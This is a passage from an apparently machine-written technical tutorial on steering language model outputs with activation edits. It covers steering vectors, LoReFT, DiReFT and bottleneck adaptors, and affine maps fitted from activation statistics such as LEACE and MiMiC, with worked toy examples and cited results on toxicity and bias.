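# Low-rank adaptors for steering language model outputs toward target attributes

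## What a steering adaptor changes inside a language model

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next word. It writes by picking a word according to those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. A steering adaptor is a small set of added numbers that changes the calculation while the weights stay frozen, or unchanged. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) similarly define their adaptors as a few parameters that modify one run of an otherwise frozen model.

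A steering adaptor is meant to give the model's text a chosen attribute. The usual example is positive sentiment, but the attribute could also be non-toxic wording, a formal style, a particular language or a topic such as weddings. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) allow any feature that people can understand, including tasks and personality traits. In practice, a reader or a classifier must be able to recognise the attribute in the text, because otherwise there is no target for training and no way to measure the result.

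### The steering task

Steered text has to show the target attribute, stay fluent and do what the user asked. Raising the attribute alone is easy, since a model that answers every question by repeating "wonderful" is positive but useless. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores all three requirements. A second language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for showing the target, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and a zero on any of them makes the combined score zero.

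Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, wrote the goal as a formula. Let p(x) be the probability that the unmodified model gives to a text x, and p(a | x) the probability that a text x has the attribute a. The text that a steered model should produce then follows

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The second factor favours texts with the attribute. The first favours texts that the original model would plausibly have written, and that is what protects fluency. A method that pursues only the second factor soon ends up with text that satisfies the classifier and reads like nothing a person would write, which is why Dathathri and colleagues added explicit terms to hold the output near the original model.

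The two standard alternatives to an adaptor are prompting and full fine-tuning. Prompting puts the request into the input ("answer cheerfully"), which needs no training but provides no adjustable setting for how cheerful the answer should be. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights by training on examples of the attribute, which can change behaviour deeply but requires storing a complete new model for every attribute. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) add in *From Weights to Activations* that prompted behaviour can shift with small changes of phrasing, and that fine-tuning can erase abilities the model had before. Prompting is still a serious competitor. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and found no activation-steering method that showed the target more strongly than their best prompting baseline without also doing more damage elsewhere.

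### From tokens to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, in a table. d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The model then carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given point in the stack is called its activation, usually written h.

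Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which many papers call the feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and all earlier ones, then uses them to mix information from their activations. In "The soup was cold and the waiter was", attention lets "cold" influence the activation at the final "was", and so the choice of the next word. The MLP block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's activation by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

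Neither block replaces the activation. Each computes an update and adds it. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer l does this:

h_mid = h_(l−1) + Attention(h_(l−1), at this token and all earlier ones)

h_l = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling of the activation before each block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, but the stream itself does no processing. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) expresses this idea in a formal proposition that the activation after any layer equals the initial embedding plus all the updates so far, and that the blocks can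 pass information to one another only through this stream.

This additive design makes steering possible. If an engineer adds a vector to the activation after layer 10, it stays in the sum, so every later block receives it as part of its input, and attention carries its influence to later tokens. The vector may not survive intact, however. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) and some MLP neurons cancel the output of earlier layers by adding its negative. The vector therefore affects the model's output directly, through the sum, and indirectly, by changing what later blocks compute. The direct effect is easy to calculate, but finding the indirect effects usually requires running the model.

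After the last layer the model turns the final token's activation into a prediction. Every token w in the vocabulary has an output word embedding e_w, again a vector of d numbers. The dot product of h and e_w (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) is the token's logit, a raw score. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, as Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, write it:

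P(w) = exp(h · e_w) / Σ_u exp(h · e_u)

where u runs over the whole vocabulary. A token becomes more probable when h points more nearly in the direction of its embedding, relative to the other tokens.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A toy model with d = 2 has only two words, "good" with output embedding (1, 0) and "bad" with (0, 1). If the last activation is h = (1, 2), the logits are 1 for "good" and 2 for "bad". Exponentiating gives 2.72 and 7.39, so the probability of "good" is 2.72 / 10.11, or 0.27. Adding the vector (1, −1) to h, while leaving the embeddings and all other weights unchanged, gives (2, 1). The logits become 2 for "good" and 1 for "bad", and the probability of "good" rises to 0.73.

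The vector (1, −1) is a steering vector: a fixed vector that the adaptor adds to activations, the same for every input. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, give the usual form,

h′ = h + αv

where v is the vector and the number α is the steering strength. At α = 0 the toy model is back to its original 0.27. At α = 0.5 the words are level, at α = 1 "good" has 0.73, and at α = 2 it has 0.95. The first unit of strength buys 46 percentage points and the second only 22, so it pays to keep the steering strength, which the engineer puts in, apart from the steering effect, which comes out in the text.

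Adding a third word to the toy model shows how stronger steering can increase the attribute but reduce fluency. The word is "the", with embedding (1, 1), and the model is completing "She read", where only "the" is grammatical. With h = (1, 2), the logits are 3 for "the", 2 for "bad" and 1 for "good", which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Steering at α = 1 swaps the probabilities of "good" and "bad" but leaves "the" at 0.67, because the steering direction (1, −1) is at right angles to (1, 1) and adds nothing to its logit. At α = 3, the logit of "good" rises to 4, above that of "the". The model now continues with "good" 73% of the time, which makes the sentence ungrammatical, and the probability of "the" falls to 0.27 even though its logit hasn't changed.

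A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and the steering vector is not guaranteed to be orthogonal to all the embeddings that grammar depends on. Most steering vectors also enter the model well before the last layer, and this arithmetic does not capture how the later blocks transform them.

### Rank, and why it saves so many numbers

A steering vector shifts every activation in the same way, even those that need no change. An edit that depends on the activation can be more selective. The simplest kind multiplies the activation h by a matrix M and adds the result to h, giving h + Mh. But if h has d = 4096 dimensions, M has 4096 × 4096 entries, about 16.8 million, to edit a single place in a single layer.

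The solution is to restrict the rank of M, the number of independent directions that the matrix can write to. A rank-1 matrix takes the dot product of h with a vector a and multiplies a second vector b by the result. Its output therefore always lies along b, and the input determines only how much of b to add. In the toy model, suppose a = (0, 1) and b = (1, −1). The activation (1, 2) has a dot product of 2 with a, so the edit adds (2, −2) and moves it to (3, 0), firmly towards "good". The activation (3, 0) has a dot product of 0 with a, so the edit leaves it unchanged, whereas a fixed vector would have shifted both activations.

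Storing that matrix takes two vectors, a and b, or 2d numbers. A matrix of rank r takes r such pairs, or 2dr numbers. Papers usually write it as a product BA, where B is d by r and A is r by d. At d = 4096 and rank 4, that is 32,768 numbers, 512 times fewer than the full matrix. A steering vector has 4,096. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives essentially these counts for the two families. A low-rank edit therefore takes at least twice as much storage as a fixed vector, though both are tiny compared with the model.

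A low-rank adaptor has few parameters, which is useful only if they are enough to produce the desired change. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) drew on earlier work, including a 2020 result by Aghajanyan and colleagues that pre-trained language models can still learn efficiently when training is confined to a much smaller, randomly chosen subspace. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change in a model's weights when it adapts to a task also has a low rank, even though the weights themselves typically do not. On GPT-3, whose activations have 12,288 dimensions, they found that a rank as low as one or two could be enough. Their GPT-3 tasks included summarising conversations and translating questions into database queries, and the model is now long out of date. The result is therefore a precedent, but it does not prove that two directions are enough for any given attribute, so the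 rank each attribute needs has to be tested. Low ranks have remained in use, and Lowet and Kurzeja chose rank 4 for their weight adaptors in 2026.

### Where these methods came from

Steering adaptors draw on research into controlling generated text and into fine-tuning models with fewer trained parameters. In 2019 Dathathri and colleagues attached a small attribute classifier, with about a thousand parameters, to the language model GPT-2. At each new token they computed which shift of the stored activations would make the attribute more likely, took three to ten small steps in that direction, and then sampled the word. A strength of zero gave back the original model. The method needed no retraining of the language model but added computation for every token. In 2023 Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, removed the classifier and the repeated optimisation. They ran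 the model on a pair of contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference to the model's activations on new prompts. On a larger GPT-2, adding a "weddings" vector at the best layer put wedding words into more than 90% of completions of an unrelated prompt, against about 2% without it. Fine-tuning research had meanwhile produced LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, in which Hu and colleagues froze the weights and trained a low-rank matrix to add to some of them. For GPT-3 this cut what had to be saved per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *ReFT* (representation finetuning, 2024) combined the two approaches by training a low-rank edit of the activations, specified by a function, a layer and a set of token positions, with 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*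 (2025) wrote steering vectors, a ReFT edit and LoRA in one notation, with the same factor α scaling each of them.

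## Choosing the form of the edit: a fixed vector or a low-rank map

Activation edits differ in how much the shift they add can depend on the activation h. A fixed vector adds the same shift for every h, a low-rank edit computes the shift from h with a linear formula, and a bottleneck adaptor inserts a nonlinear function into that formula. The more flexible forms have more parameters to learn from the same examples, so the most flexible one isn't automatically the best. The parameter counts below are for one edit at one layer of a model with d = 4096.

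### The fixed vector

The steering vector, h′ = h + αv, is the smallest form, with 4,096 numbers plus the strength α. *On representation steering* estimates that it adds about 0.0002% more computation for a typical model with 7 billion parameters. A rank-4 edit needs roughly eight times as much arithmetic, which is still negligible, so speed hardly affects the choice.

A fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, so it can't change the differences between them. For two activations g and h, the vector cancels out: (g + αv) − (h + αv) = g − h. This is often what the engineer wants, because the differences carry the content of the text, and a hotel review should still be about the hotel after steering. But a fixed vector is a problem when inputs start with different amounts of the attribute and should all end with the same amount.

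The restriction holds only at the layer of the edit. Later blocks are nonlinear, so the same shift can affect different inputs differently, and vectors at several layers can together have a large effect. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) froze all the original weights, trained one vector per layer, and matched a reasoning model in which reinforcement learning (training on a reward for correct answers) had tuned every weight. The vectors made up 0.0016% of the parameters. One vector at each of 32 layers with d = 4096 comes to 131,072 numbers, about that share of an 8-billion-parameter model.

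### Two activations that need different shifts

A two-dimensional example shows where a single vector fails. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation holds sentiment and the second holds the subject of the text. Two inputs have activations (−1, 3) and (1, 5). An engineer wants to set the first coordinate to 2 for both inputs without changing the second.

To reach the target first coordinate of 2, the activation (−1, 3) needs a shift of +3 and (1, 5) needs +1. The average shift, v = (2, 0), gives (1, 3) and (3, 5), so one activation falls short of the target by 1 and the other overshoots it by 1. Changing the strength to α = 1.5 gives first coordinates of 2 and 4, and α = 0.5 gives 0 and 2. Any fixed vector leaves the first coordinates 2 apart because it shifts both activations by the same amount.

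How much this matters depends on the target. If any value of 2 or more counts as positive and overshooting does no harm, α = 1.5 solves the task. The vector fails when overshooting damages fluency, or when the target is a specific level of the attribute, such as a particular reading level or a tone that is formal but not pompous.

### LoReFT: overwriting a few coordinates

LoReFT, the main variant in *ReFT*, handles this case by setting a coordinate to a target value. Its formula is

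h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where R and W are matrices of size r by d, b is a list of r numbers, and Rᵀ is R with its rows turned into columns. That makes 2dr + r numbers, or 8,193 at rank 1 and 32,772 at rank 4.

The product Rh contains the dot product of the activation with each row of R, which gives the activation's current coordinates along r chosen directions. Wh + b gives the coordinates it should have. Subtracting Rh from Wh + b gives r corrections, and multiplying by Rᵀ converts them back into a vector of d numbers.

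The rows of R are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. As a result RRᵀ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing when it multiplies a vector. Multiplying the edited activation by R then gives

Rh′ = Rh + RRᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b

The old coordinates cancel, so the edited activation has exactly the target coordinates along the rows of R. Its component orthogonal to those rows is unchanged. If the rows were not orthogonal to each other, a correction along one would change the coordinate along another, and the old values would no longer cancel.

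A rank-1 edit with R = (1, 0), W = (0, 0) and b = 2 is enough for the two activations above. It shifts the first coordinate by 2 minus its current value, which is +3 for (−1, 3) and +1 for (1, 5). The results, (2, 3) and (2, 5), are both on target, and the second coordinate is unchanged.

Setting W to zero erases whatever the model had stored along that direction, but a non-zero W can keep part of it. With W = (0.5, 0) and b = 2, the first coordinates become 1.5 and 2.5, so half of the original gap remains. If W equals R, the terms in h cancel and the edit adds only the constant vector Rᵀb. LoReFT can therefore do anything a fixed vector can at the same layer, if training finds the right values.

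The formula comes from a kind of experiment in interpretability research. To find out whether certain directions carry a property, researchers run the model on a second input, take its activation s, and copy the coordinates of s along those directions into the activation of the first input:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

If the output changes as though the first input had the second one's property, the directions encode that property. LoReFT replaces the copied coordinates Rs with a learned prediction, Wh + b, so it needs no second input at inference.

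### DiReFT: the same edits, trained differently

DiReFT drops the orthonormal rows and the −Rh term:

h′ = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

W₁ and W₂ are unconstrained r × d matrices, so the parameter count is again 2dr + r. In the example, W₁ = (−1, 0), W₂ = (1, 0) and b = 2 give the same shifts of +3 and +1.

DiReFT can make exactly the same edits as LoReFT, even though it removes a constraint. Every LoReFT edit is a DiReFT edit with W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R. Conversely, for any W₂, we can choose orthonormal rows R that span the same directions, so that W₂ᵀ = RᵀT for some r-by-r matrix T. LoReFT with weights TW₁ + R and bias Tb then produces the identical edit. Any difference in results must therefore come from how training proceeds.

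*ReFT* presents DiReFT as faster to train than LoReFT but slightly less accurate. On eight commonsense reasoning tasks, LoReFT averaged 80.2% and DiReFT 79.0% with LLaMA-7B, and 86.6% and 85.4% with Llama-3 8B. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and a gap of about one point is a weak reason to choose either method. One advantage of LoReFT is that an engineer can interpret Wh + b directly as the edit's target value, whereas in DiReFT that value is spread over both matrices.

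In both forms, the shift is limited to r directions, and its size along each one can only be a linear function of the activation plus a constant.

### A fixed direction with a calculated amount

Between the fixed vector and a freely trained rank-1 edit there is a useful compromise. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the steering vector but calculate its strength afresh for every token:

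h′ = h + (c · h + c₀)v

The vector v comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the attribute in the model's activations. It stays fixed while training adjusts only c and the constant c₀. The edit is a rank-1 DiReFT with W₂ fixed in advance. It stores 8,193 numbers, 4,097 of them learned from examples of the desired text. If c is zero, the edit just adds a fixed vector with strength c₀.

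In one of their demonstrations, the model replies in JSON, a data format with named fields. Steering made the sentiment of one field more positive and that of another more negative within the same reply, while the model still copied a third field correctly and kept the format valid. A fixed strength can only push the whole reply towards one sentiment.

A probe direction that is kept fixed also still detects the attribute. Hsu and colleagues tested this on 11 concepts, averaging detection accuracy over all layers. The probe directions reached 93% to 97%, depending on the model. Directions learned by ReFT and LoRA reached only 68% to 74%, barely better than random directions. An engineer who wants to both monitor and steer an attribute has good reason to fix the direction first.

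### The bottleneck with a nonlinearity

A linear formula can't apply an edit to some activations and turn it off for others. Suppose a third activation, (4, 8), should stay unchanged because its first coordinate is already above the target of 2. It lies on the straight line through the first two activations, so any linear formula, with or without a constant, that sets their first coordinates to 2 must also set the third's to 2. LoReFT would therefore lower it from 4 to 2, whatever the rank.

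The bottleneck adaptor avoids this by placing a nonlinear function φ between its two matrices. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, write it as

h′ = h + W₂φ(W₁h)

The two matrices have the usual 2dr parameters, and a constant inside φ adds r more. With this constant and a φ that sets negative numbers to zero, the edit can add max(0, 2 − x) to the first coordinate x. Values of −1 and 1 then both become 2, while 4 stays the same.

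The nonlinearity uses up some of the capacity, though, because each unit's output is never negative and so can push in only one direction. Reproducing an ordinary linear unit takes two of these units, since x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). At equal rank the nonlinear form therefore differs from the linear one, but Adila and Cooper (2025) warn in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* that it isn't necessarily more expressive. In their tests, the linear adaptor did better on models with 1 billion parameters. The nonlinear one usually did better on models with 4 billion, but they give no figures for those models, so the result deserves little weight. In 2026 Adila and colleagues concluded that linear edits were enough to recover a fine-tuned model's behaviour.

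Adila and Cooper's 2025 work complicates that conclusion. They subtracted a base model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version to get the exact shift each activation needed. Nearly all the shifts lay within a few directions. But when they replaced the shifts with the best linear prediction from the activation, the model's output probabilities were often further from the fine-tuned model's than ReFT's were. A small r may therefore be enough to hold the shifts even when no linear function of the activation predicts them well.

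The counts for all the forms are close once the rank is fixed:

| Form | Shift added to h | Numbers at rank 1 | Numbers at rank 4 | How the shift depends on h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed vector | αv | 4,096 | not applicable | Not at all |
| Fixed direction, calculated amount | (c · h + c₀)v | 8,193 | not applicable | Size varies linearly |
| LoReFT | Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | 8,193 | 32,772 | Linearly, within r directions |
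| DiReFT | W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) | 8,193 | 32,772 | Linearly, within r directions |
| Bottleneck | W₂φ(W₁h) | 8,192 | 32,768 | Nonlinearly, within r directions |

A full affine map has no rank limit. It requires 16,781,312 parameters, but engineers can calculate them from activation statistics instead of training them.

### What two toy studies found about data

How the best form depends on the amount of data is clearest in small artificial tasks, where the experimenter controls the difficulty. *Steering Clear* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2024) compares steering vectors with more expressive adaptors that use projections. The task is multi-label classification, in which a network assigns several labels to each input, such as a colour and a shape. Steering means editing the activations so that the network outputs a chosen value for a chosen label. The study makes this task harder in three ways.

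They varied how densely the features were packed (roughly the number of features divided by the number of dimensions), the number of attributes to steer, and the number of values an attribute could take. When features are densely packed, a shift meant for one can easily affect others. Attributes with several values are also hard for a fixed vector. With three colours, for example, moving an input to "red" takes one shift if it starts at "blue" and another if it starts at "green", and a fixed vector can only average them. A low-rank edit can erase the old colour and write in the new one.

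As tasks became more complex, steering vectors did worse, while the expressive adaptors did worse only when data was scarce. With little data, steering vectors usually outperformed the adaptors at every level of complexity.

*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering*, a toy study from 2024, introduces LoReSt, which adds a low-rank shift that depends linearly on the activation. The study gives a clear example where adding a fixed vector is not enough. LoReSt beat steering vectors when the task called for a more complex transformation or when the activations were confined to a restricted space. On easy tasks, it needed more data to match them.

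Counting parameters explains much of the data result. Suppose there are ten training activations in 4,096 dimensions, and the direction of the edit is already known. A rank-1 edit still uses 4,097 numbers to set the ten amounts. Unless the activations are affinely dependent, infinitely many choices of those numbers reproduce the ten amounts exactly, including any noise in them, and most of those choices will do badly on new inputs. Fitting a fixed vector sets only the average amount, and averaging reduces the noise.

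Layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside a transformer, helped both LoReSt and the vectors considerably. The example with two activations suggests why. Dividing each activation by its length is a simple stand-in for the rescaling. Without steering, the first coordinates of (−1, 3) and (1, 5) become −0.32 and 0.20, a gap of 0.51. After the fixed shift of (2, 0), they become 0.32 and 0.51, a gap of only 0.20. The rescaling therefore provides some of the dependence on the input that a fixed vector lacks.

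Neither study tested a language model, and both covered only attributes with separate categories, whereas sentiment and formality come in degrees. *Steering Clear* also leaves out superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The trade-off between flexibility and data probably applies to language models too, since the counting argument doesn't depend on the setup, but a low-rank edit could overtake a vector at a very different point.

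### Which attributes need a shift that depends on the input

Hsu and colleagues compared a fixed strength with a calculated one on 11 tasks, using the same directions for both, in four language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each task had only ten example completions, and the prompts never mentioned the target behaviour. The scores below are averages over the four models.

| Steering target | Fixed strength | Calculated strength |
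| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5 | 93.8 |
| Step-by-step mathematics | 42.0 | 76.0 |
| Translation into Chinese or French | 43.3 | 65.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Overblown vocabulary | 81.8 | 77.0 |

For sentiment and style, the fixed vector was as good or slightly better. This makes sense because a push towards positive wording can be much the same at every token, whereas translation needs a different change at each word. The individual scores are rough, since each is based on 50 test prompts per model, and the standard deviation across models was over 30 points for mathematics.

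The mathematics result is also weaker evidence against fixed vectors than it looks. The fixed method used one strength for all layers, while the calculated strength could vary by both layer and token, so the comparison changes two things at once. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* reached full reinforcement-learning performance with fixed vectors trained directly at each layer rather than taken from a probe. A poor score may therefore come from how the vector was obtained, so it is worth training the vector directly before giving up on fixed vectors.

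Making the edit depend on the input doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Hsu and colleagues also tried a gate, a small classifier that scales the vector up when it detects that steering is appropriate, which has the form of a rank-1 bottleneck. Compared with the plain vector, the gate raised the average score from 65.1 to 67.7 with Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 51.3 to 49.0 with Llama-3.2-1B. They attribute the weak results partly to the gate's training, which covered when to steer but not how much steering produces good text.

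They succeeded with ten completions, even though vectors won with little data in the toy studies. But ten completions provide far more than ten training signals, because the model makes a prediction at every token. Most of the probes were also trained on 200 labelled prompts, so the direction didn't have to come from the completions. The rank-1 ReFT edits, which had to learn both direction and amount from the ten completions, beat the fixed vector in three models and fell just short of it in the fourth.

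### Choosing the form and the rank

Before training anything, an engineer can check how consistent the needed shift is by taking pairs of examples, with and without the attribute, and comparing the activation differences across pairs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vector steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. They also found that the cosine similarity among the differences (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) predicted how well the resulting vector would work.

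Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can miss the failure in the two-activation example. The shifts needed there were (3, 0) and (1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 1. The lengths of the differences also need checking, although a difference between paired examples only approximates the shift that a new input will need.

The choice then goes roughly as follows:

- If the differences agree in direction and length, use a fixed vector, however much data there is. Use one as well if examples are very scarce, or if overshooting does little harm.
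- If they agree in direction but vary in length, take the direction from labelled prompts and learn the amount from a small set of completions.
- If they point in several directions and there are at least some dozens of good completions, train a LoReFT or DiReFT edit.
- Add a nonlinearity only if data are plentiful and a linear edit damages inputs that should have stayed as they were.

The rank has to be at least the number of independent directions among the needed shifts, and little evidence supports making it much higher. Hsu and colleagues saw no consistent gain from higher-rank versions of ReFT and LoRA with their ten completions. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* used rank 4 for its ReFT and LoRA adaptors, with 72 training pairs per concept. *ReFT* varied rank and the amount of training data separately in an older instruction-following test on Llama-2 7B. Halving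 LoReFT's rank lowered its win rate against a reference model from 85.6% to 84.1%, while cutting the training data to a sixty-fourth lowered it to 81.9%. A sensible search starts at rank 1 and doubles the rank as long as results on held-out prompts improve.

A fixed vector is worth training in any case, as a baseline. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 post, reports that the effect of vectors varied widely from input to input, and that steering failed for many behaviours at every layer and strength tested. But vectors that worked on inputs like the training examples tended to work on other inputs too, so a quick trial on a few kinds of prompt is fairly informative. The extra parameters of a low-rank edit are worthwhile only if it beats the vector on held-out prompts.

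## Fitting an affine map from activation statistics

An engineer can also compute an edit without gradient training. The engineer runs the frozen model on source texts, which lack the attribute, and target texts, which have it, and records activations at one layer, either at the last token of each text or averaged over its tokens. The engineer then computes each set's mean activation, μ_s or μ_t, and covariance matrix, Σ_s or Σ_t, which holds the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. A formula turns these statistics into an affine map, h′ = Ah + b, that moves the source activations to where the target activations lie.

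### Erasing an attribute is not steering towards it

The theory comes from work on concept erasure, which removes information about an attribute from activations. Activations are guarded with respect to an attribute if no linear classifier predicts it with lower expected loss than the best constant output. *LEACE* (2023) proves that, for convex losses such as the usual cross-entropy, guardedness holds exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. A linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, and with a convex loss, spread around that average cannot reduce the expected loss. A constant output is therefore optimal when the means are equal, but when they differ, varying the output slightly along the difference lowers the loss.

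LEACE is also the name of the smallest affine edit, in average squared distance, that makes the means equal. For an attribute with two classes, let δ = μ_t − μ_s, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of all the activations together. If Σ is invertible, the LEACE formula simplifies to

h′ = h − (q · (h − μ))δ, with q = Σ⁻¹δ / (δ · Σ⁻¹δ)

The edit needs no training. It is rank-1 because it moves an activation h only along δ, by an amount that depends linearly on h. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise notes that, for a two-class attribute, LEACE removes at most one direction once a rescaling has equalised the variances.

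Suppose activations have one dimension, with equal numbers of source and target activations, a source mean of 0 and a target mean of 3. LEACE sends every activation to the overall mean, 1.5. That suits a classifier that should ignore gender, but it is the wrong edit for toxicity. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery* that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might write toxic text more often. Steering moves only the source activations, so both means end up at 3 instead of 1.5.

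### Matching the means gives a translation

Singh and colleagues look for the affine map that changes the source activations as little as possible, in average squared distance, while moving their mean to μ_t. They solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter argument. Let Δ = h′ − h be the shift that an activation receives. The condition on the means fixes the average shift at δ. The average squared length of a random vector is the squared length of its average plus its variance around that average, so

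E‖Δ‖² = ‖δ‖² + E‖Δ − δ‖²

The first term is fixed, and the second is zero only if every activation receives the same shift δ. The optimal map is therefore the translation h′ = h + μ_t − μ_s. The same argument holds for nonlinear maps, so they can't do better either.

The result gives an after-the-fact justification for the most common steering vector, the difference in means. But it doesn't show that this vector steers best. "Smallest" refers to the distance between activations, and a small change in a sensitive direction can damage the text more than a larger change in another direction.

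### Matching the covariances as well gives MiMiC

Source and target activations can differ detectably even when their means are equal. Suppose the source activations in the example have a standard deviation of 1 and the target activations a standard deviation of 2. After the translation, both have a mean of 3. If both are normally distributed, 13% of the target activations lie more than 3 away from that mean, but only 0.3% of the shifted source activations do. The later, nonlinear blocks could respond to this difference. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that even a linear classifier trained on guarded activations for another task can reveal a guarded two-class attribute through its predictions, if the classifier has more than two classes.

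Singh and colleagues therefore add the condition that the covariances match, AΣ_sAᵀ = Σ_t. They call the solution MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals":

h′ = μ_t + A(h − μ_s)

A = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2)

Here Σ^(1/2) is the matrix square root and Σ^(−1/2) its inverse, so the formula requires variance in every direction. To derive it, expand the average squared shift under both conditions:

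E‖Δ‖² = ‖δ‖² + tr(Σ_s) + tr(Σ_t) − 2 tr(AΣ_s)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on A, so the best A is the one that makes tr(AΣ_s) as large as possible. Every matrix that satisfies the covariance condition has the form Σ_t^(1/2) Q Σ_s^(−1/2), where Q is a rotation or reflection. The trace is largest for the Q that makes A symmetric with positive eigenvalues, which means that A stretches or shrinks the activations along perpendicular axes without turning them. Only one such A exists, and it is the one in the formula.

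In one dimension, the covariance condition is A² × 1 = 4, so A is 2 or −2. Both values satisfy the conditions, although the proof in *Representation Surgery* ends with the remark that the conditions alone determine the map. The least-squares criterion selects A = 2, which has an average squared shift of 10, compared with 18 for A = −2 and 9 for the plain translation.

The translation moves an activation of h = 1 to 4, while MiMiC moves it to 3 + 2 × (1 − 0) = 5. The activation started one standard deviation above the source mean. MiMiC keeps it one standard deviation above the target mean, but the translation puts it only half a standard deviation above. The translation's error is more worrying when steering from the wide group to the narrow one. An activation of 7 is two standard deviations above the wide group's mean of 3. MiMiC moves it to 2, which is two standard deviations above the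 narrow group's mean of 0, but the translation moves it to 4, which is four standard deviations above. Activations that far from the mean may be unlike anything the later blocks handled in training.

If both sets of activations are Gaussian, MiMiC's formula above is also the optimal transport map, which moves one distribution onto the other with the least total squared distance. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the two covariances are equal, A becomes the identity and only a translation remains. If the activations are not Gaussian, MiMiC still matches the means and covariances but can leave other differences, such as separate clusters.

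### What covariance matching achieved

In 2024, Singh and colleagues tested both maps on toxicity with GPT-2 large, a 2019 model. They fitted the maps to the last-token activations of comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic, then applied them to the model's final activation at each generation step. The selective version edited an activation only if it lay closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. They sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts and scored their toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic classifier. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent output or, on a fixed text such as Wikipedia, less damage to the model.

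| Edit | Average score of the most toxic continuation | Proportion rated toxic | Perplexity of the output | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Translation, selective | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| MiMiC, selective | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Translation, all activations | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| MiMiC, all activations | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

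MiMiC removed more toxicity than the translation but reduced fluency more. Neither matched the best method in the comparison, DExperts, which relies on fine-tuned models and reached 0.21 and 0.02 with an output perplexity of 27.2. Singh and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was fitting on last tokens and then editing every token.

The last row shows a risk specific to maps with a linear part. In the one-dimensional example, an activation of 5 already belongs to the target group. The translation moves it to 8, but MiMiC doubles it and adds 3, which gives 13. The further an activation already lies in the target direction, the further MiMiC moves it. An engineer who uses such a map therefore needs a reliable test for when to apply it.

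Covariance matching had a clearer benefit in a classification task. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from a language model's activations on their biographies, and measured how much its rate of correct predictions differed between men and women. With Llama 2 7B activations, the gap was 0.143 without an edit, 0.133 with LEACE, 0.139 with the translation and 0.085 with MiMiC, while accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original 78.6%. In a second test, on dialect and sentiment, the translation and MiMiC did about equally well.

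### Why 100 examples cannot determine a full covariance

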